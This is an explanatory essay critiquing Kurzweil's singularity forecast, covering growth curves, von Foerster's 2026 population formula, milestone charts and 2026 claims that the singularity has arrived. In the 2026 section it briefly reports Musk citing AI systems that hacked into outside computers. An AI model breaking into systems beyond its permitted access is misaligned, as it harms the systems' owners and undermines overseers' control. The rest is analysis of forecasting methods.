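# Critiques of the singularity forecast: trend extrapolation and the complexity of biology

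## What the singularity forecast claims and what its critics dispute

The technological singularity is a predicted period when technology changes so fast that it transforms human life in unforeseeable ways. People who expect one, usually within decades, are called singularitarians. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known case for it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He forecast that machines would equal and then vastly exceed human intelligence in the first half of this century, and that people would re-engineer their bodies, overcome ageing and merge their minds with their computers. His evidence was a set of charts showing computing power, and the technologies that depend on it, growing exponentially or faster. Some critics doubt that such growth can last. Others doubt that it answers many questions about biology, because a faster computer does not by itself explain how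 a genome builds a body or how a brain produces a mind.

### Three meanings of one word

The mathematician John von Neumann used the word "singularity" about technology in the 1950s, in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam later wrote down. Von Neumann observed that progress was accelerating and seemed to be nearing a point beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. He meant technology in general, and the statistician I. J. Good added superhuman machines to the idea in 1965. Good argued that a machine far better than every person at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than people can, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, and that machine could design a better one still. He called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first superhuman machine before 2000.

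Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the word with a different emphasis. His list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, dates his first printed use of the idea to a magazine column of January 1983. A decade later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described a point at which existing models of the world stop working because minds greater than human ones have begun to drive events. He wrote that computers might become able to think, networks might "wake up", people might become superhuman by working closely with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. He wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030.

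Kurzweil sees the singularity above all as a merger of people with their technology. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) describes brains extended by layers of artificial neurons that run on remote computers, so that AI becomes part of the person instead of a rival. He stresses that the word "singularity" is a metaphor, because growth becomes extremely fast but never infinite. Unlike Vinge, he believes that people today can say meaningful things about life after the singularity, and he makes many predictions about it.

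Runaway self-improvement, a limit to prediction and a human-machine merger could all happen together, but they need not. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argued that the moderate versions of such ideas support one another while the strong versions conflict. For example, extending today's computing trend to 2099 assumes that the superhuman minds arriving before then will neither speed up the trend nor make the future unpredictable, which contradicts both Good and Vinge. The computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found that careful accounts share three ingredients (acceleration, a break with the past, and superintelligence) but describe two different events, one in which the superintelligence is a machine and another in which it is an enhanced human. He complained that writers who mix them up have caused endless confusion. Only the second requires advances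 in neuroscience or medicine.

### The 2026 claims that it has begun

In 2026 the leaders of several AI companies said that the singularity was near or had arrived. *AI singularity explained*, by Harsh Shivam, collects their statements. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said on 20 May that humanity stood in the "foothills" of the singularity. Elon Musk said on 22 July that "We are in the Singularity", and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said much the same on a podcast released on 25 July.

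Altman and Musk did not obviously mean the same thing. Max Zahn, in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), took Altman to mean that AI can now improve itself. But as Shivam points out, Altman's essay of June 2025 had described only a "larval version" of self-improvement and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code unaided. Musk, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, pointed to AI systems that had hacked into outside computers and solved open problems in mathematics. Neither ability is the same as designing a successor. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in March that human-level AI was effectively here, but still dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*.

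In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, replied that none of the executives had defined the term. He then tried the usual definitions. If the singularity means technology beyond human control, he argued, it has not arrived, because people can still switch the machines off. If it means a merger through brain-computer interfaces, that has plainly not happened either. If it means Good's ultraintelligent machine, he found the claim laughable and said current systems could do at most two of the ten tasks on his own list for human-level AI. His complaint about definitions does not depend on that count, but such counts go out of date quickly. His dates from July 2026, and on 1 August OpenAI published computer-checked results on ten mathematical problems that had been open for at least a decade.

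Once people agree on what the singularity means, their dispute narrows to a question they can check. In TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026), the technology investor Steven Boykey Sidley and the computer scientist Benjamin Rosman both used self-improvement as the test. Sidley thought AI had passed it and Rosman did not. The evidence that Shivam collected shows how informed people could differ. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its main codebase. In one of its research experiments, Claude agents closed 97 per cent of a performance gap, after two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of it in about a week. Much of the loop that Good described was therefore running, but people still decided what was worth doing. In the experiment, they had chosen the problem and written the scoring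 rules.

None of this bears on the merger, because an AI that writes most of its successor's code leaves human brains and bodies as they were. A reader who hears that "the singularity" has begun may wrongly suppose that Kurzweil's medical and neurological forecasts have also come true.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil derives his dates from a general claim about progress. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that evolutionary processes speed up because each stage supplies the tools for the next, as when engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. He counts biological evolution as one such process and technology as its continuation. The results, such as speed or value for money, therefore grow exponentially, doubling in a constant time. He added that as a technology gets cheaper and more useful, people invest more in it, which shortens the doubling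 time itself.

Kurzweil grants that any single technology eventually reaches its limits, but argues that engineers then move to another. His main evidence is a plot of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century, showing how many instructions per second a thousand dollars bought. The machines use five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, applies only to integrated circuits. By Kurzweil's figures, computing power per dollar doubled every three years before 1950, every two years by the 1960s and every year by 2001.

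He extends the same reasoning to technical progress as a whole. He believes its pace doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Ten doublings multiply the pace by 1,024. Counting each decade at its final pace gives 20, 40, 80 and so on up to 10,240 years of progress, for a total of 20,460. A smoothly rising curve gives about 15,000, but the choice of method hardly matters. The forecast depends on whether "progress" can be measured at all and whether it really doubles every ten years.

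The computing trend has stronger support. Kurzweil calculated in 2024 that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. That is about thirteen and a half doublings, or one about every sixteen months, so exponential growth had plainly continued. But sixteen months is longer than the one year he reported in 2001 and 2005, and his claim about the second feedback implies that the doubling time should have kept shrinking.

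### The argument and its dates

The part of the forecast that concerns bodies and brains rests on an argument that one can set out in four steps.

1. The computing power that a fixed sum buys grows exponentially.
2. This growth carries on from one technology to the next, so the limits of any single technology do not stop it.
3. Biology and neuroscience are turning into information technologies, and so they will advance at a similar pace.
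4. Therefore people will understand and re-engineer the human body and brain within decades.

The argument depends most on the third step, which requires a few terms. An organism's genome is its complete set of DNA, the molecule that cells copy and pass on when they divide. A neuron, or nerve cell, carries signals in the brain. A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another; Kurzweil estimates that a human brain has a hundred trillion of them. An action potential is the brief electrical pulse that travels along a neuron and triggers its signals to other cells.

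Kurzweil's favourite evidence for step 3 is the sequencing of the human genome. In 1990, he recalls, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and many scoffed at a plan to finish within fifteen years. The project succeeded because the technique kept improving exponentially. He expected brain research to progress in the same way. He said that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year and that researchers already had working models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. But the genome project produced a sequence of letters, and the biological critics question whether an understanding of what the letters do will arrive at the same speed.

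These are his principal dates.

| When | What Kurzweil expected | Year of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| About 2010 | Supercomputers with enough power to emulate human intelligence | 2005 |
| About 2020 | The same power in a machine the size of a personal computer | 2005 |
| Mid-2020s | A detailed understanding of how every brain region works, and effective software models of human intelligence | 2005 |
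| 2029 | Human-level AI, shown by passing the Turing test | 1999, repeated in 2005 and 2024 |
| By the early 2030s | Medicine that cures diseases and meaningfully lengthens healthy life | 2024 |
| 2030s | Direct links between the brain's outer layers and remote computers | 2024 |
| About 2040 | Uploading: copying a particular person's mind into a computer | 2005 |
| 2045 | The singularity, with human intelligence extended millions of times over | 2005, repeated in 2024 |

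A machine passes the Turing test if people who converse with it in writing cannot tell it from a human. Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine will pass by 2029, under rules stricter than most versions of the test.

In 2005 Kurzweil placed the brain models before the Turing test in his timeline because he expected researchers to scan the brain, work out its principles and build machine intelligence from them. By 2024 he was citing large language models such as GPT-4 as signs that the 2029 forecast was on track, and he credited the advances to new algorithms and large stores of data. Engineers had not needed a detailed account of every brain region. The objection that neuroscience is moving too slowly therefore weakens the forecasts of uploading and the merger much more than the forecast of human-level AI.

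### Where each critic aims

The physicist Theodore Modis disputes the first two steps. He argues that real growth follows an S-curve, which starts out nearly exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. Kurzweil already accepts S-curves for single technologies, so their remaining disagreement is over step 2 and whether a new technology will always be ready when the old one levels off. One of the charts of accelerating milestones in Kurzweil's 2005 book uses Modis's own compilation of the data. Another physicist, Jonathan Huebner, challenges the broader law behind the argument. He counted innovations relative to the world's population and concluded that their rate had long been falling. The computer scientist Toby Walsh supposes, for the sake of argument, that machines will reach human-level intelligence, but questions why runaway improvement should follow, since a smarter machine may find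 the next improvement harder to make.

Three other criticisms concern step 3. The biologist PZ Myers objects that nobody can read a brain's design from a genome, because a body develops through interactions among its molecules and cells that the DNA sequence does not list. The science journalist John Horgan points out that neuroscientists have not deciphered the neural code, the rules by which the activity of neurons carries perceptions, memories and intentions. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argue that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the harder it becomes to understand it further, an effect they call the "complexity brake".

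Vinge reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge conceded that there might then be no singularity, because engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of design and hardware performance would level off.

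Most of these critics dispute the date of the singularity but accept that it could happen. Allen and Greaves allowed that one might come one day. Marcus expects superintelligence eventually, though probably not this decade, and thinks brain-computer interfaces may need many decades or even centuries to become what Kurzweil imagines. Modis and Huebner go further, since growth that levels off, or has already peaked, may never lead to a singularity.

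Exponential growth makes it hard for a critic to refute Kurzweil's forecast by saying only that the brain is more complicated than he thinks. For example, the ten-billionfold shortfall that Vinge's minority feared would close in about 33 years if computing power doubled every year, and in about 44 years if it doubled every sixteen months. To argue that the singularity is centuries away, a critic has to show that the doubling will stop, or that understanding of genomes and brains does not double along with computing power.

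## Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

Whether computing power will stop doubling depends partly on which curve its growth follows. An exponential grows for ever but never becomes infinite, a hyperbola reaches infinity on a definite date, and an S-curve levels off. For a long time, the data can look much the same in all three cases.

### The three equations

Each curve follows from a rule about how fast a quantity x grows at any moment. This speed, dx/dt, is the change in x per unit of time t. Dividing it by x gives the growth rate, often expressed as a percentage per year.

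| Curve | Rule | Solution | Growth rate as x rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dx/dt = rx | x = x₀e^(rt) | Stays at r |
| Hyperbolic | dx/dt = cx² | x = x₀/(1 − cx₀t) | Rises in proportion to x |
| S-curve (logistic) | dx/dt = rx(1 − x/M) | x = M/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | Falls from r towards zero |

Here x₀ is the value at time zero, r and c are constants, e is about 2.718, M is the ceiling, and m is the date when the S-curve is halfway up.

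A quantity that grows exponentially takes the same time to double however large it has become. At 2 per cent a year, that is about 35 years. Infinitely many doublings would take infinitely long, so the formula gives a finite value for every date.

In hyperbolic growth, each doubling of x also doubles the growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long. A quantity that starts at 2 per cent a year first doubles after 25 years, then after another 12.5, then another 6.25. Infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. The solution in the table gives the same date, because its denominator reaches zero when t equals 1 divided by the starting growth rate, which is 1/0.02, or 50 years. Exponential growth at a constant 2 per cent would produce less than a threefold increase in that time.

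A singularity at a finite date therefore requires the growth rate to rise fast enough as the quantity x grows. If the growth rate never exceeds some maximum, the curve stays at or below an exponential growing at that maximum rate, so it remains finite. A growth rate proportional to any positive power of x, however small, leads to infinity at a finite date. A growth rate proportional to the logarithm of x gives a "double exponential", whose doubling time keeps shrinking but whose value is finite at every date.

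Kurzweil says that investment shortens the doubling time of computing power, but that growth never becomes infinite. Both claims can be true if growth is double exponential. He chose 2045 as the date for a level of capability that he considers transformative, and none of his formulas becomes infinite then.

An S-curve describes growth towards a limit. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, explains that the speed of this growth is proportional both to the growth so far and to the growth that remains. The number of rabbits in a fenced field rises slowly when there are few to breed and when little room is left, and fastest when the field is half full. If x is the number of rabbits and M is the most the field can hold, the growth rate is proportional to x(1 − x/M). While x is tiny compared with M, the factor (1 − x/M) is almost 1, so growth is almost exponential.

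### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

Suppose an exponential and an S-curve with ceiling M start from the same small value with the same growth rate. When the exponential reaches E, the S-curve reaches approximately E/(1 + E/M). The S-curve is therefore about 1 per cent below the exponential when E is 1 per cent of M, and about 9 per cent below it when E is 10 per cent of M. When E equals M, the S-curve has reached only half its ceiling.

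Suppose the quantity doubles every two years and a forecaster has data up to the point where the exponential reaches 1 per cent of the ceiling. The exponential will equal the ceiling after 6.6 more doublings, or about 13 years. The only sign of the ceiling in the data is a shortfall of 1 per cent from the exponential, which is smaller than the error in most economic or historical statistics. A ceiling ten times as high would produce a shortfall of only 0.1 per cent. The forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate from the same data, and a slightly lower estimate would account for most of the shortfall.

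Waiting makes an S-curve easier to distinguish from an exponential but leaves less warning time. Careful measurement can detect the gap between the two curves by 10 per cent of the ceiling, but the exponential is then only 3.3 doublings, or less than seven years, from the ceiling.

Modis's chapter unintentionally shows how much the ceiling of a fitted S-curve can depend on the period chosen. He fitted S-curves to world population over two periods. The data from 1900 to 2009 gave a curve that flattens out during this century, below ten billion. The data from the year 0 to 2000, in steps of fifty years, gave a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, which humanity would reach around the year 2700. He puts the uncertainty at up to 75 per cent either way, so even the bottom of his range is about 440 billion. The population in 2000 was around a third of one per cent of the 1.75 trillion, and at that stage an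 S-curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. His margin of error presumably assumes that one logistic curve describes the whole of history. The other fit suggests how wrong the ceiling may be if that assumption fails.

### How much growth is left

Modis nevertheless believes that every natural process that looks exponential turns out to be an S-curve, and some of his forecasts have done well. An S-curve he fitted to American AIDS deaths up to 1988 had a ceiling of 2.3 per cent of all deaths. By 1995 the share of deaths due to AIDS had stopped rising near that level.

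Modis uses S-curves to estimate how much growth Kurzweil's trends have left. Kurzweil had written of the "knee" of an exponential, the point where it seems to turn sharply upward. Modis points out that an exponential has no such point, and that the apparent bend moves with the chart's vertical scale. He therefore defines the knee as the moment when a process that still looks exponential begins to have serious effects on society, and he looks for limits on when that can happen.

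When an S-curve has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15 per cent above it, and Modis thinks nobody could then confuse the two. A process that still looks exponential has therefore reached at most 13 per cent of its ceiling and has at least a sevenfold rise left. He also argues that a process below about 10 per cent of its ceiling cannot yet matter much, and compares it to a seedling a tenth of the height of the full-grown tree, which a rabbit can still destroy. In his historical cases, he places the knee of the curve between 7 and 13 per cent. For American oil production, he places it in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses and cumulative output was 7 per cent of its eventual ceiling. Growth after the knee could then be at most 14-fold, or roughly one further factor of ten.

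The lower figure of seven follows from the shape of the curve, assuming that there is a ceiling and that a 15 per cent gap is visible. The upper figure is based instead on three examples and on the idea that nothing has serious effects until it reaches about a tenth of its final size. But a computer's effects on society depend on what it can do, and a machine may be very useful even at a billionth of what physics allows.

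Computing has far outgrown Modis's estimate. In 2005 Kurzweil was writing about an approaching knee, and he calculated an 11,200-fold gain in computing power per dollar for the years to 2024, which is 800 times Modis's 14-fold maximum. Modis took that maximum from American oil production. He allowed at most a factor of eight for the number of transistors on a chip, but he applied the limit of 14 to any variable that might contribute to a singularity by the middle of the century.

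In a reply printed with Modis's *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Kurzweil said he had never denied that single technologies follow S-curves. His law concerns measures such as calculations per second per dollar, which had kept growing through at least four changes of technology. He dismissed Modis's cases of AIDS, car accidents and economic output because none is an information technology, and said the number of Internet users was bound to level off because the number of people is limited. He accepted that physics ultimately limits computing, but calculated that it could still improve by a factor of trillions.

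A trillionfold improvement is about 40 doublings. That would take 40 years at one doubling a year, or more than 50 years at the slower average pace since 2005. Either way, growth could continue past 2045. Both men therefore accept that growth has a limit, but their estimates of that limit differ by a factor of around a hundred billion.

Modis had anticipated the argument from successive technologies. He holds that a chain of small S-curves adds up to a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In his model, the small curves are longest around the middle of the large one and get shorter towards its end. If new computer models start to replace one another three times as often as before, he infers that the technology behind them is about 87 per cent exhausted. Kurzweil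 would instead take the faster replacement as a sign that progress is accelerating. The size of the gains is a better test, because each step near the end of Modis's large curve adds less than the one before, while on an exponential each step of equal length adds more.

Kurzweil was too quick to call this larger curve irrelevant. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes his model as a "cascade of S-curves", and four successful changes of technology are good evidence that such a cascade can continue for a long time. But whether the next technology will be ready depends on physics and engineering, and cannot be determined from a curve drawn through the earlier ones.

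An S-curve has the same weakness, because its ceiling is an extrapolation too. When Modis fitted one to transistor counts, he required it to reach a ceiling by the late 2020s. He took that date from engineers' expectation that Moore's law would run out, not from the data. In discussing his two very different ceilings for world population, he suggested that further S-curves might one day raise the population from the lower to the higher, which is the same argument Kurzweil makes about computers.

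In another comment on Modis, Vinge asked instead how much computing power and what software would be enough to produce superhuman intelligence, and whether progress would get that far. This is a better question than whether growth is exponential, because S-shaped growth prevents a singularity only if it levels off before reaching that point.

### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a famous forecast in *Science*, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". It predicted that the human population would approach infinity on that day, which has now passed, if it went on growing as it had for two thousand years. The calculation was serious, but the choice of day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs for *Scientists predicted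 doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026) that it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the calculated date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

Biologists commonly assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise, and the population follows an S-curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that people might be different because they can communicate and form coalitions. A larger population can cooperate on better technology, which keeps more people alive, so the growth rate may rise with the number of people. As DeGeurin (2026) notes in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, von Foerster assumed, correctly, that human ingenuity would keep the world mostly fed. He worried instead that people would run out of room.

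In symbols, the growth rate of the population N is aN^(1/k), where a and k are constants. The solution is N = K/(T − t)^k, where K is another constant and T is the date of infinity. The three researchers collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and looked for the constants that fitted them best. They obtained

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. Since k is almost 1, the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population, as in the hyperbolic row of the earlier table. The formula typically missed the 24 estimates by about 7 per cent.

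Population history looks more like hyperbolic growth than exponential growth. Modis quotes figures of about 150 million people at the time of Christ, 700 million in the middle of the seventeenth century and 1.2 billion in 1850. The growth rate was thus about 0.09 per cent a year over the first period and 0.27 per cent over the second. By the 1960s it was about 2 per cent.

Shendruk (2026) writes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960. If it had kept following von Foerster's formula, it would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025, according to the same article. The next table compares the formula with the United Nations figures in Infoplease's *Total Population of the World by Decade, 1950-2050*. The growth columns give the increase over the preceding ten years.

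| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error of formula | Growth, formula | Growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.04 | −8% | | |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.71 | −12% | 17% | 22% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | −11% | 21% | 20% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.28 | −5% | 27% | 19% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.08 | +13% | 37% | 15% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.96 | +57% | 59% | 14% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.79 | +241% | 143% | 12% |

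The formula gives about 480 billion people for 1 July 2026, while the projection in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) is 8.30 billion.

### Why it seemed to work, and what broke it

The historian Alan MacEachern, in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), dates the forecast's failure to around 1993, when the population began to fall behind it. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, similarly found the population still slightly ahead of the formula in 1994. Both are right about the totals, but the growth columns show that growth fell behind the forecast much earlier.

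In the 1960s the population grew faster than the formula implied. The World Bank's *Population Growth for World* puts the rate above 2 per cent a year from 1963 to 1970, when the formula implied between 1.5 and 1.8 per cent. Medicine and sanitation had cut death rates in many countries while birth rates stayed high. Growth then slowed, whereas under the formula it should have kept accelerating, and by the 1980s it was well below the implied rate. But the population had already risen so far above the predicted total that the prediction did not overtake it until the mid-1990s. By 1990 the forecast's central assumption, that more people means faster growth, had been false for about twenty years, yet the predicted total was off by only 5 per cent, and someone who checked only the totals might have concluded that the forecast was coming true.

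The formula's early predictions were also unremarkable, because a hyperbola becomes clearly different from an exponential only as it nears its date of infinity. The formula implied growth of 1.5 per cent a year sixty-seven years before that date, and only 2.7 per cent in 1990, rates that an ordinary exponential could have matched.

Von Foerster's formula did not clearly beat the experts, although admirers have said it did. The United Nations' *World Population Totals for 1980* lists the organisation's successive projections. Those of 1951 and 1954 were 26 and 18 per cent too low for 1980, and the formula did better. But the projection of 1957, three years before von Foerster's paper, was 5 per cent too low for 1980 and 3 per cent too high for 2000, compared with 11 per cent too low and 13 per cent too high for the formula.

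Mathematicians and demographers objected immediately, calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd" in letters to *Science*. The demographer Harold Dorn wrote in 1962 that events would prove the forecast unreliable in record time, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). He was wrong, at least about the totals. Others pointed out that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. This rules out an infinite population, but the formula's doubling time did not fall below nine months until 2025, so the objection could not show that the forecast for 2000 or 2020 was wrong.

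The formula failed because people began having fewer children. The population growth rate peaked at about 2.1 per cent within a few years of the paper and had halved by 2020 as births per woman fell, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Goes Up…* (2021). Modis attributes the slowdown mainly to rising living standards, which gave people things they would rather do than raise more children. If he is right, the technology that was supposed to speed up population growth slowed it instead. A larger population may still have produced more inventions, but they no longer made it grow faster. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

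Von Foerster and his colleagues recognised that people could stop the process. They proposed a deliberate population control policy that would cut the birth rate to about half, and the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, though families mostly made the change themselves. Their mistake was to expect growth to keep accelerating unless society organised to stop it.

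### What carries over to technology

The paper reassured readers that it was extending the record by only 4 per cent, which was true in years. But the population in its formula had doubled fewer than five times over the two thousand years of data, and it had to double more than three times again by 2020 and infinitely many times by 2026. For a growing quantity, the number of further doublings is a better measure of how far a forecast goes beyond its evidence than the number of years. Kurzweil's forecasts also go far beyond their evidence by this measure. At his 2001 doubling time of one year, the period from 2005 to 2045 requires 40 doublings.

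The date of infinity was also much less certain than the good fit suggested. With the other constants unchanged, shifting the date within the paper's own margin of five and a half years means the forecast for 2020 could be anything from 15 to 130 billion. *End of the world in 2026?*, a later re-examination of the model, found that a date near 2100 also fits reasonably well with k raised to 1.17. The date at which a hyperbola becomes infinite is hard to find in early data, as is the ceiling of an S-curve.

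The American historian Henry Adams made this kind of forecast before von Foerster. Fisher and Severini recount that Adams started from the doubling of coal output, extended the idea to human thought, and in 1909 predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Whenever a formula gives an infinite number of people or machines at some date, actual growth must depart from the formula before then. We can't tell from the formula whether this will happen early, as it did with population, or only after the world has changed beyond recognition.

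Kurzweil's forecast does not have this defect, because his exponential never becomes infinite. The slowdown in population growth does not imply that computing must slow down too, because families decide how many children to have for reasons that have little to do with the price of computing.

World population growth stopped accelerating long before the totals made the forecast look wrong, so anyone who believes a trend is accelerating should check the growth rate as well as the level. Similarly, the doubling time in computing, which Kurzweil expected to shrink, has lengthened since 2005. That counts against his claim of faster-than-exponential growth, but it does not mean that growth is about to end. The world's population has more than doubled since 1970, even though its growth rate has been falling for most of that time.

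Alexander (2019), in *1960*, an essay on von Foerster's equation, argues that for most of history more people meant more inventors, whose inventions supported still more people. This loop broke in the twentieth century when population growth slowed, and machinery only partly made up for it because industry still needed human researchers. Alexander suggests that AI might restore the loop by turning money directly into researchers, since a company can buy more computers without waiting for people to be born and educated. For growth to become hyperbolic again, though, the additional researchers would have to make enough discoveries to fund a still faster increase in their own number.

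## What the charts of accelerating progress measure

Progress in general has no agreed unit that researchers can count, as they can count people or transistors. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns nevertheless covers all progress, from the evolution of cells to the invention of the computer. To show that this whole history has been speeding up, he measured the time between important events.

### The milestone chart

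Kurzweil plots each event by how many years ago it happened and how many years passed before the next event on his list. Both axes are logarithmic, with each step multiplying the years by ten, so the origin of life and the personal computer fit on the same chart. By his dates, two billion years passed between the origin of life and the first complex cells, but only fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points in between lie close to a straight line, which he reads as continual acceleration, first in biological evolution and then in technology.

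Kurzweil expected readers to suspect that he had picked events to suit his case, so he redrew the chart from fifteen lists, including those of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. This produced a thicker band with the same trend. He drew it a third time from 28 "canonical milestones", which Modis had made by grouping similar events from different lists.

*The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) warned that these lists were weaker evidence than they looked. Modis had collected most of them himself. One came from the biochemist Paul Boyer without dates, and Modis supplied the dates. Another consisted of Modis's own guesses, and the remaining twelve lists had heavily influenced both. One of those twelve was a class assignment a biology professor had posted online. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was Modis's average of thirteen of the others. So Kurzweil had fewer independent sources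 than he thought, though that alone would not make the points fall in a line.

The chart also stops well before the present. Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should have been about a week apart by then. Kurzweil replied that extending a line on such a chart is invalid, because a logarithmic scale of years before the present cannot show future dates. He said the chart shows only that change has accelerated in the past, so by his own account the milestone chart cannot date the singularity. For forecasts, he said, he uses charts with an ordinary time axis.

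### How memory can produce the line

It is doubtful that the charts even show past acceleration. Part of the apparent acceleration comes from arithmetic. If an event happened fifty years ago and another has followed it, the gap between them cannot exceed fifty years, so the gaps between recent events are always short, whatever the pace of history.

The long gaps between ancient events may come from forgetting. Suppose exactly one notable thing has happened in a village every year for centuries, so the pace of change is constant. The village chronicler, who remembers recent years much better than distant ones, lists seven events, the latest from a year ago.

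| Years ago | Years to the next event on the list | Events forgotten in between |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 32 | 31 |
| 32 | 16 | 15 |
| 16 | 8 | 7 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each gap is half the age of the event that begins it, so the points form a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If the chronicler had listed every event, all the gaps would have been one year and the line would have been flat.

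Modis himself conceded that fading memory would be enough to explain the whole pattern. When an acquaintance told him that Facebook was as important a milestone as the Internet, he wondered whether anyone would think so in a thousand years.

The milestones in the village follow almost the same formula as those in the chart. Kurzweil calls the acceleration exponential, but Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, showed that a hyperbola fits the canonical milestones much better. The number of milestones per year is about 2.054/(2029 − t), where t is the year. In the village it is 2/(T − t), where T is the year in which the chronicler writes the list, so the rate always becomes infinite in the present. Korotayev's rate becomes infinite in 2029, 29 years after the year Modis had taken as the present. But 29 years makes almost no difference to the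 age of an event thousands of years ago, so the 2029 date depends largely on the last few milestones.

The best support for the chart comes from a second list. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled about twenty turning points in the history of life and civilisation, without knowing of Modis's work or using any of the same sources. When Korotayev fitted the same kind of curve to Panov's list, he got nearly the same constants and a date of 2027. He concludes that the regularity is real, although he expects the pace of change to slow after that date. The match makes it unlikely that the flaws in Modis's lists created the pattern. Fading memory could still explain it, because Modis and Panov both looked back from around 2000 and relied on scholars who know the recent past in more detail.

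History may well have accelerated anyway. By Modis's dates, writing, printing and the computer all appeared in the last twentieth of the time since modern humans emerged, and it is unlikely that an earlier computer existed and was forgotten. But the chart would look much the same if progress had been steady and people had forgotten more of the older events, so we cannot use it to measure how strong the acceleration was.

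Critics who use milestones have the same difficulty. Modis fitted an exponential to his milestones, and it predicted the next three for 2009, 2015 and 2018, and one every six days by 2022. An S-curve predicted the next for 2033. Some twenty years after his first forecast, Modis reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that the three milestones the exponential predicted by 2018 had not appeared. World-changing events plainly did not start arriving every six days, so the exponential failed. But someone who counts the smartphone as a milestone would dispute that none had appeared by 2018, and Modis has no rule for settling that dispute.

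### Innovations per head

Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, tried to avoid this problem by counting many more events. He took 7,198 developments since the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The curve he fitted to the results peaks in 1873. He estimated that technology had reached 85 per cent of its economic limit by 2004, and that innovation per head would fall below the best rate of the Dark Ages by 2024.

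The result depends heavily on dividing by population. Huebner acknowledges that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth. By his figures, the world's population grew 3.77-fold between 1900 and 2000, so innovation per head could have fallen by 73 per cent without reducing the total. Even his "Dark Ages" rate of three innovations a year per billion people would produce about 24 a year with the world's 2024 population. Innovation per head is a reasonable measure of how hard it is for the average person to invent something, but Kurzweil's forecast depends on the total, because one person's invention can benefit everybody.

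Huebner's list is subjective too, as he admits. It includes 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions. He argues that removing such minor improvements would make the recent decline steeper. That may be so, but historians may also not yet have recognised which recent inventions matter most, which would make the decline look steeper than it was.

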